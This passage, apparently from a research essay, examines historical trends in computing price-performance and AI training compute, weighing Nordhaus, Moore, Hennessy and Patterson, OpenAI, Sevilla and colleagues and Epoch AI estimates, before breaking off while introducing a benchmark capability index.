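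Such errors cannot remove the break, however. If computing per dollar had grown 57% a year from 1900 to 1945, it would have risen more than 600-million-fold, but the best machines before the war were at most 100 times as fast as a clerk. Nordhaus switched from addition time to broader measures in about 1944, just when the break occurs. The switch did not create the break, since addition speed alone grew at nearly the same rate as his full index from 1900 to 1978. The break also has an obvious cause, the arrival of relays, vacuum tubes and the stored program within a few years of each other.

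The rest of the popular story has weaker support. The pre-war data are too sparse to show whether growth was linear, slowly exponential or absent, and growth after 1945 was very uneven. On a logarithmic scale, the acceleration in 1985 was larger than the one in 1945, though it followed a slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain. A change in the sample may partly explain the slowdown. The median machine in his data had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had displaced larger ones in the sample.

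After the break in computing, even very fast progress had little effect on total economic output at first, because computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945, compared with 2.3% in 2000.

### One curve through every machine

Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and later Kurzweil drew one continuous curve through much the same history. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007) describes how Kurzweil extended the trend in chips back through vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical machines, and concluded that the rate of progress was rising. He called the pattern a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate also grows exponentially.

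The investor Steve Jurvetson discussed this chart in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He wrote that each technology follows its own S-curve, while the long trend continues through the Great Depression and both world wars without meaningful change. This contradicts Nordhaus, who found a major break in the trend during World War II. The chart's smoothness is also weak evidence that slumps did not matter. If computing per dollar grew 50% a year and then stopped growing for three years, the curve would end up about half an order of magnitude lower than if growth had continued. That gap is hard to see on an axis covering more than a dozen orders of magnitude, and Nordhaus's early estimates are uncertain by about as much.

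In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Lila Rieber and a colleague tried to check Kurzweil's version but could not find his data sources or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. In their own data, computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but other measures had left their exponential trends at different dates. Processor clock speed did so in 2004. The capacity of new memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard-drive prices stopped falling after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011.

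They also describe a dispute over the word "exponential". The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had denied that computing trends were exponential in the strict sense of growing at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had called them linear, which he had not, and pointed out how much better his new computer was than the one he had used in 1967.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea of a rising growth rate formally. They used six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the record-setting values. They fitted

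y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 times the size of λ every year. With λ at −0.1, for example, a doubling time of seven years would reach zero in about a century. The estimates of λ were significantly below zero in all six series, so constant exponential growth failed in every one.

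Nagy and colleagues then tried two alternatives, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponential stretches joined at whatever date fitted best. By the Bayesian information criterion, the two stretches fitted better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola fitted better than the double exponential in four. But the differences were too small to choose between the models. Nagy and colleagues declined to treat the fitted break dates as technological revolutions, citing Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

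Nordhaus still has the better case for a real change in the 1940s, because the electronic computer is a cause identifiable without fitting a curve. Based on the fits alone, a sharp break and a smooth acceleration would be about equally plausible.

### Moore's forecast and its correction

Moore's law covers a much narrower quantity, the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that transistor density had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. He had only a few years of data, but predicted that the doubling would continue. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the US Air Force had already been extrapolating trends in aircraft technology in the early 1950s.

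In 1975 Moore looked at the data again and lengthened the doubling time. Nordhaus gives the revised figure as 18 months, but John Hennessy and David Patterson give two years, as do Nagy and colleagues. Intel's later chips fit two years much better. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* counts 2,300 transistors on the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million on the Pentium 4 of November 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.5 billion transistors, and Moore's original rate 1.2 trillion.

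Moore's forecast is a good example of how to forecast a trend, because he chose a quantity that anyone could count, stated a rate, and changed the rate when new data didn't fit it. His second rate held for another quarter of a century. Hennessy and Patterson say in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that progress began to fall behind that rate around 2000, and that by 2018 chips had about a fifteenth of the transistors the rate implied.

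In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing had already been falling rapidly for twenty years when Moore wrote, so Moore's law did not start the fast regime. From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew faster than Moore's law implied, because designers were making transistors switch faster and using them better, as well as fitting more of them on a chip.

### Five eras of processor speed

Hennessy and Patterson, in *Computer Architecture*, divide the history of single-processor speed since 1978 into five eras.

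| Years | Growth in speed | Doubling time | Main reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% a year | 3.5 years | Better manufacturing |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Simpler instruction sets and several instructions at once |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Limits on power, and a move to several cores per chip |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years | Limits to splitting up programs |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years | The slowing of Moore's law on top of the earlier limits |

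The second era began when designers simplified the basic instructions a processor carries out. This freed space on the chip for fast memory and made it easier to work on several instructions at once. The earlier 2012 edition of *Computer Architecture* calls the resulting 17 years of growth above 50% a year unprecedented in the industry.

That growth depended on Dennard scaling. As transistors shrank, each one used less power, so a square millimetre of chip used about the same power however many transistors it held. When this stopped, designers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip.

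Working on several instructions at once was also reaching its limits, because the processor must predict which way a program will branch. A modern processor may have 60 instructions under way, about 15 of them branches. To get all 15 right nine times out of ten, it must predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time, since 0.993¹⁵ is 0.90. Wrong predictions waste work and energy. In tests, one Intel chip wasted an average of 19% of its instructions.

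Manufacturers therefore put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Amdahl's law limits how much this helps:

speedup = 1/[s + (1 − s)/n],

where n is the number of cores and s is the share of the work that has to run in sequence. If s is 1%, then 64 cores run a program only 39 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times as fast.

Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that calculations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s to 2009. In later work, Koomey put the doubling time since 2000 at more than two and a half years. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said that performance per watt used to rise 2.8-fold with each chip generation, but only about 1.3-fold after Dennard scaling ended.

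These causes make the boundaries between eras more convincing than ones drawn only from fitted slopes, because engineers can measure power and heat separately from speed. They do not establish the exact years, though. Clock speeds stalled around 2004, but Hennessy and Patterson describe Dennard scaling as slowing significantly in 2007 and nearly gone by 2012.

The number of eras also depends on what the historian wants to explain. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, describes the same forty years with a single growth rate of 1.4 times a year, which compounds to about a millionfold. Multiplying the gains of the five eras gives only about 55,000-fold. The single rate covers total throughput, which includes a gain of about 32 times from using many cores, more than enough to account for the difference.

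### The slowdown in cost

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For ordinary processors, computing per dollar grew 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year to 2015 and about 3% a year after that. They chose 2005 as a possible break because of Dennard scaling, which is better than picking it from the chart, and 2015 mainly to space the dates evenly. They say in their summary that the slowdown began only in the mid-2010s, but in their own results the growth rate fell more after 2005 than after 2015.

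Progress was faster in graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and later became the main hardware for AI. Their computing per dollar grew 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people did on each kind of chip, so they tried several assumptions, which gave combined growth rates of between 4% and 21% a year for 2015 to 2022.

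The doubling time rose on all these measures, whereas under a hyperbola or a double exponential it would have kept shrinking. This is a fair out-of-sample test of the accelerating curves, and they failed it for chip prices. However, Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, thought that parallel machines, cloud computing and better software had made up for the slower improvement in chips in many applications.

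### Exponential computing, linear gains

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the benefits of faster computers in five fields by fitting performance in each to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Observations | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
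| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration at BP | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Gains in chess take so much computing power because the number of positions to evaluate multiplies with each move a program looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, a program must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. The computing power that chess programs used grew 38% a year between 1957 and 2019. Based on the fitted line, that growth should have added 34 Elo points a year, and the programs gained 37.6.

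The evidence varies a lot between fields. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for five systems. Their oil result comes from one company because they had too little data on two others and did not trust the data on a fourth.

Another problem is that the percentages in the last column include some of the gains from better algorithms, because algorithms improved over the same years as hardware and the regressions used computing power alone. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments within each field. For example, the designers of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated that ten times the speed was worth 200 Elo points. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer. Algorithms must therefore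 have mattered more than the unexplained 12% suggests.

Whether the gains in chess are linear depends on the scale. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Programs that gain 37.6 points a year therefore improve their odds against a fixed opponent by 24% a year, which is exponential growth. The weather result is harder to rescale, because a forecast error in degrees has a natural zero. The fitted line cannot continue forever, because no forecast based on imperfect measurements could reach zero error. The three-day error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, and the line would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases in computing.

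If these relationships hold, results improve more slowly when hardware progress slows. A chess program that relied only on faster single processors would have gained about 44 Elo points a year at the growth rate of 1986–2003, but fewer than four at the rate since 2015. Its owners could maintain the earlier pace only by buying more hardware or finding better algorithms.

### Spurts in chip prices since 2023

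AI chips have improved much faster than ordinary processors. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips had grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is still far below the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the researchers divided the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, covering 24 kinds of chip over the 12 quarters to the end of 2025.

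Epoch AI's estimate does not show that progress sped up from the 21% a year that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs. Coyle and Hampton measured performance in one standard number format, while Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, which includes gains from hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to make, but Nvidia's at their sale price, which includes a large profit margin.

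The growth came in spurts. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but roughly 100% a year during the move to Blackwell chips. The latest spurt may have been ending when the data stopped, because the average rose only about 2% in the last quarter of 2025.

Spurts like this can make a break test falsely indicate a new growth regime. Fitting separate lines to the first six and last six of Epoch AI's quarterly averages gives a Chow F statistic of about 29, far above the 5% critical value of 4.46. An analyst could conclude that a new regime began in mid-2024, although the data show only one change of product. The test assumes that each quarter's error is independent, but a new chip raises the average for many quarters in a row. For the same reason, Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% is probably too narrow if Epoch AI resampled the quarters as independent readings.

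A trend line has to cover several generations of chips to give a good estimate of the underlying rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016. That is also growth of 49% a year, which is some evidence that the recent average does not just reflect an unusually favorable choice of years.

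## Compute used to train AI models

Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. Estimates cover systems from the 1950s onward, and since 2018 researchers have divided the record into four eras, then two, then three. A 2024 analysis of the years since 2010 found no clear boundary for most models. The researchers used overlapping lists of systems and similar methods for estimating compute. They disagreed mainly because they included different systems, ended their series at different dates, and treated a few very large game-playing programs differently.

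### How to estimate a training run

Many developers never publish how much compute they used. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes two ways to estimate it, and AlexNet, an image-labelling network from 2012, illustrates both.

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations. For each example, a neural network makes a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how each connection should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and each forward pass took about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions. The total is 1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3, or 4.9 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). Another way is to multiply the training time by the speed of the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors,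 each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If they averaged a third of that speed, the total is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The two methods rarely agree so well, and for recent models there is often too little information to use either properly. Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades its figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each with 90% confidence. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, in the least certain group because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For some models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It advises leaving those figures out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

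Errors like these distort the growth rate less in a long series. If the last model in a ten-year series used three times as much compute as estimated, the yearly growth factor calculated from the endpoints is about 10% too low. In a two-year series, the same error makes it 42% too low.

### Four eras with one growth rate

OpenAI's original chart covered 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, training compute rose 300,000-fold. Along the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold rise.

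OpenAI divided the history of training compute into four eras by what limited the size of a training run. Before 2012, researchers rarely used graphics processors for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, they mostly used one to eight of them, because few groups had the software and equipment to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 processors, but adding more brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and specialised chips raised that limit for at least some applications.

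The scheme is a fairly convincing history of engineering obstacles, but it has only one growth regime. OpenAI drew a single straight line through the last three eras, and its chart had no data for the first.

OpenAI chose the 15 systems because they were well known and "used a lot of compute for their time". It also listed several important results that did not use much compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind later language models. Training the Transformer took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the compute used to train Google's translation system the year before.

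OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But if higher spending had accounted for nearly all the growth, a $5 million purchase growing tenfold a year would have passed a trillion dollars in little more than five years.

### Two eras and the missing winters

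In November 2019 OpenAI added about ten older systems to its analysis of training compute, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network it dates to 1959. It now identified two eras, with compute doubling about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. It also concluded that AI winters and periods of excitement had little effect on training compute.

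The data are too thin to support much of a conclusion about winters. The chart labels no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, a 1987 program that learned to pronounce English, so there are no data for the supposed winter of 1974–1980. There are a few systems from the later winter, but OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older estimates. If compute normally doubled every two years, a complete six-year halt in growth would leave it at an eighth of the expected level, which is within that margin of error.

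OpenAI also counted only systems that learn from data, which leaves out the expert systems of the 1980s boom. The chart does show that compute grew enormously between the 1950s and 2012, whatever the pattern of growth within that period.

### A trend declared over

Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that the fast trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), he added seven newer systems to OpenAI's list and found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have risen more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. The paper puts the doubling time he found at over two years.

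The 3.4-month trend failed this fair out-of-sample test. The result was weaker evidence that rapid growth had ended, because it depended heavily on using AlphaGo Zero as the starting point. From AlexNet to GPT-3, compute doubled every 4.8 months.

### Three eras from 123 systems

Sevilla and colleagues then assembled a much larger dataset of 123 "milestone" systems released between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example because it had more than 1,000 citations or was historically important. The selection was more subjective for systems from 2020 onwards, because they had little time to collect citations.

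The growth rates come from straight lines fitted to the logarithm of compute. The intervals around them come from resampling the systems 1,000 times and multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates.

| Trend | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5 times |
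| Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3 times |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3 times |

The first two intervals are far apart, so the acceleration around 2010 is hard to dismiss, even though the earlier line is based on only about one system every three years. The intervals for regular-scale and large-scale systems overlap, and Sevilla and colleagues accept that the slower growth of large-scale systems may be noise. They also suggest possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret.

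The dataset covers only final training runs, not the trial runs developers use to choose settings. It also favours systems described in English-language academic papers. Recent obscure papers are easier to find than decades-old ones, so Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to change the estimated rates slightly.

### 2010 or 2012

Many histories start the deep-learning era with AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. The compute data can't show which date is better, because the doubling time is almost the same for systems since 2010 (5.6 months) as for those since 2012 (5.7 months), and there is no visible jump at either date.

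The case for dating the start of the deep learning era to 2010 is that earlier systems had already done each of the things AlexNet is famous for, which are being large, training on graphics processors and beating older approaches by a wide margin. Researchers were training image networks on graphics processors by 2006, and a network from 2010 had nine hidden layers to AlexNet's eight. Other networks had already set records in recognising handwritten digits and in modelling language. The leading speech recognition laboratories turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its contest in September 2012.

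This is a good argument that the change of method began before AlexNet, but a weaker one for 2010 in particular, since some of the same evidence would also fit 2006 or 2009. The growth rates barely depend on the choice, so a historian can use either date without changing the main result.

### A group chosen by eye

The third era has much less support. Sevilla and colleagues decided from the chart which systems belonged to a separate large-scale trend, then chose a numerical rule that would select them. The rule counts a system as large-scale if its Z-score is above 0.76. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of a system's compute exceeds the average for systems of about the same date.

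This is post hoc fitting. They call the decision intuitive, admit they are not confident in the distinction, and write that "there is room for alternative interpretations of the data". They also tried lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Large-scale systems, 2016–2022 | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
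| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The growth rates hardly change when the cut-off moves slightly, but this doesn't test whether there are two groups, because any widely scattered set of systems would still have an upper part. A single bell curve would put 22% of systems above the 0.76 cut-off, and the actual share was 24%. At the lowest cut-off, the share was 39%, compared with about 30% for a bell curve, which is at most a hint of a separate group.

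Sevilla and colleagues also argue that companies had become willing to spend far more on flagship projects. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These sums are large, but they fall over time, so they are at least as consistent with a few exceptional projects as with a new era of spending.

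Another check covers only systems that set a new record for compute. Record compute doubled every 19.9 months before 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. After that, it doubled about once a year if two versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included, but grew about as fast as before 2016 if they are left out.

Estimated doubling times for training compute were similar in vision (6.0 months) and language (4.8 months). The estimate for games was 4.5 months, but its uncertainty interval was so wide that it included falling compute. This complicates the case for the third era, which supposedly began with a game-playing program.

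### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

The 2018 and 2022 analyses give quite different growth rates for the deep-learning era. Sevilla and colleagues traced the difference by fitting their own data over the period OpenAI had studied.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Fitted compute, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012–December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 | 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP |
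| December 2017–February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP |
| September 2012–February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² FLOP |

Over the same years, the growth rate in the larger dataset is almost the same as that of OpenAI's 15 systems. Most of the difference between the two analyses' overall estimates comes from the four years that followed.

Growth over the whole period is slower than growth in either half because the second line starts well below where the first ends. The last column shows the first line ending at 10²¹ FLOP and the second starting at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, so a single line through both halves has to be flatter than either. The drop does not necessarily mean that anyone trained smaller models in 2018. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raise the end of the first line, and the second half has twice as many systems in a shorter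 time, many of them probably more ordinary.

Sevilla and colleagues consider whether a single trend slowed a little after 2017 or a group of large-scale systems split off in late 2015 and made OpenAI's line too steep. They prefer the second explanation, partly because the single trend failed to predict what came after 2017. But that failure would also be expected if a single trend had slowed, so it is not strong evidence for two groups.

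### The 2024 revision

By May 2024 Epoch AI, the research group behind the 2022 paper, had 333 training compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier analysis. It estimated that compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, close to the earlier estimate of 4.4.

Epoch AI then used BIC, for which lower scores are better, to compare a single exponential with three alternatives: one whose growth rate can change once, one whose level can also jump, and a hyperbola. It repeated the comparison for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at their release.

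| Models | Single exponential | Change of rate | Change of rate and level | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1,351.9 | 1,358.1 | 1,361.3 | 1,354.5 |
| Top ten | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| Top ten without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |

For notable models as a whole, the single exponential scores best, though not by enough to rule out an acceleration. The date of any break is also very uncertain. The best estimate was December 2018, but the interval ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the series.

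For the top ten, however, an exponential with a break fit every resampled dataset better than a single exponential, with growth slowing around the start of 2018. The later growth rate was 4.2 times a year without the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3 with them, because their very high compute just before the break makes later growth look slower. Epoch AI left them out as untypical, since most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

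The figure of 3.3 also depends on requiring the two lines to meet. If a jump between them is allowed, the fit with the AlphaGo systems improves further, and the later rate becomes 4.4. Epoch AI warns that both the date and the rates are sensitive to choices like these.

Cross-validation gives the slowdown less support than BIC does. Without the AlphaGo systems, allowing the growth rate to change reduces the average squared error on held-out models only from 0.53 to 0.51. The slowdown probably happened, but a forecaster who ignored it would have done almost as well on this test.

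Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but that experiments beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. This explanation resembles OpenAI's history of engineering obstacles, except that in Epoch AI's explanation an obstacle changes the growth rate.

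The definition of a frontier model affects the estimated growth rate at least as much as the break does. Training compute for the top ten models has grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010. The 2022 rule, which uses a Z-score threshold of 0.76, gives a factor of 3.7 from the same database. Compounded over 14 years, the two rates differ by a factor of about 150. Varying the group from the top five to the top twenty only moves the rate between 5.2 and 5.4.

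Between June 2017 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, about twice as fast as for the frontier of AI as a whole. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about a factor of 5 a year around mid-2020, near the release of GPT-3. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and growing quickly until they became the largest models in AI. Someone who followed only language models would therefore date the slowdown to 2020, two years after the slowdown at the wider frontier.

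### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

To check its preferred growth range of 4 to 5 times a year, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and projected the training compute of the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The same calculation can be done with the other rates.

| Growth rate | Projected compute for March 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
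| 6.9 times a year (frontier models, 2010 to June 2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 times a year | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 times a year | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2 times a year (notable models, 2010 to June 2020) | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| A doubling every two years | 8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Projections using growth rates of 4 and 5 closely bracket the estimate, but this is not an out-of-sample test because Epoch AI chose that range using data that included GPT-4. The rates of 3.2 and 6.9 provide a fairer test because they use only data from before GPT-4. Their projections also bracket the estimate, but differ from each other by a factor of almost nine.

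OpenAI's original growth rate gives a figure about 15 times higher than the compute estimate for GPT-4, and doubling every two years gives one about 25 times lower. The GPT-4 estimate could itself be wrong by a factor of 31, so neither discrepancy is quite conclusive by itself. Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also fits the middle of the range.

### The estimate that changed

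Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the figures used in the earlier analyses, a revision that affects much of this history. The new figure most likely leaves out the compute used to simulate games. Whether to count it depends on how training compute is defined. The program could not have learned without the games, but they produced training data and did not themselves adjust the network.

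On the new figure, compute rose only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. OpenAI's 300,000-fold comparison no longer holds. Lyzhov's comparison also fails, because GPT-3 would have used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Both conclusions still hold in part, however. Google's translation system of September 2016 is listed at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which means that training compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to that system. Over nearly three years after that, the largest figure on the list rose by a factor of only 1.3. Several bigger systems then raised it more than tenfold in September and October 2019, the last of them AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The list therefore shows both the very fast growth that OpenAI found and the stall that Lyzhov found, but the stall started before OpenAI published and ended before Lyzhov wrote.

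The start of the large-scale era also looks less distinct. The first version of AlphaGo, from October 2015, is listed at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but a language model from December 2014 had already used 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

These comparisons use individual record-holders, so they are only as reliable as the few estimates behind them. But they show how much the date assigned to a break can depend on one decision about what to count.

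### Growth up to November 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in total. The estimate covers the five largest models at any time. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's regression on 428 models gives a factor of 4.7 a year, although the headline above the chart still gives 4.4.

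The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and calculates that another five years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000. Its chart uses Epoch AI's data, so its figure is not independent confirmation.

People have declared the trend over at least once more since Lyzhov. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how headlines in late 2024 announced the end of scaling and the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. The disappointment was over how little the extra compute had improved the model, but the amount of compute used in training kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4.5.

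Recent growth is harder to measure. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates ends in September 2025, and Grok 4 is still the largest training run for which it gives a figure. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.2 times a year, a little below the headline rate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 times as much as Grok 4. If that is right, growth has slowed, but one guess isn't enough to establish that.

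Steady growth in training compute can look like a take-off if people count the models above a fixed compute threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A chart of that count would stay at zero until 2025 and then rise steeply.

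### From a slower exponential to a faster one

None of these studies found a linear stage before the deep-learning era. On the trend line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues, compute rose from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, or about 48% a year. Linear growth between the same endpoints would have reached 10¹⁴ FLOP by 1981. The fitted exponential reaches only 2.4 × 10⁹ by then, about 40,000 times less. Errors of an order of magnitude in the old estimates are much too small to explain that gap.

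Training compute was therefore already growing roughly exponentially before 2010, and it grew several times faster afterward. The nineteen systems from before 2010 are too few to show that the earlier rate was constant. Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth accelerated smoothly over the whole record, but left that for later work. Since 2010, however, a plain exponential has fitted the frontier better than a hyperbola, and the clearest change in frontier growth has been a slowdown.

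Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the ten largest models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. The number of chips in a run grew 1.7 times a year, the length of runs 1.5 times, and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Faster chips alone would have doubled compute about every two years, the rate OpenAI found for the decades before 2012. Developers got the rest of the growth by buying more chips and running them for longer.

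## Benchmark indices and the break dated to 2024

Training compute measures what developers put into a model. Researchers mostly measure the resulting capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A single benchmark can track progress only for a short period, often a year or two, because earlier models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Researchers have therefore combined dozens of benchmarks into a single index, in which Epoch AI found a break in April 2024. Epoch AI later linked the break to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The first reasoning model came out five months after the break.

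### One scale for many tests

The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied it to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula:

expected score = 1/[1 + e^(−α(C − D))].

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope describing how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

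Suppose model A took only an easy benchmark, model B took only a hard one, and both scored 62%. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, so a score of 62% puts each model's capability 5 points above the difficulty of its benchmark. Comparing the two models requires a third model that took both benchmarks. If the third model scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, its capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder, and model B is 20 points more capable than model A.

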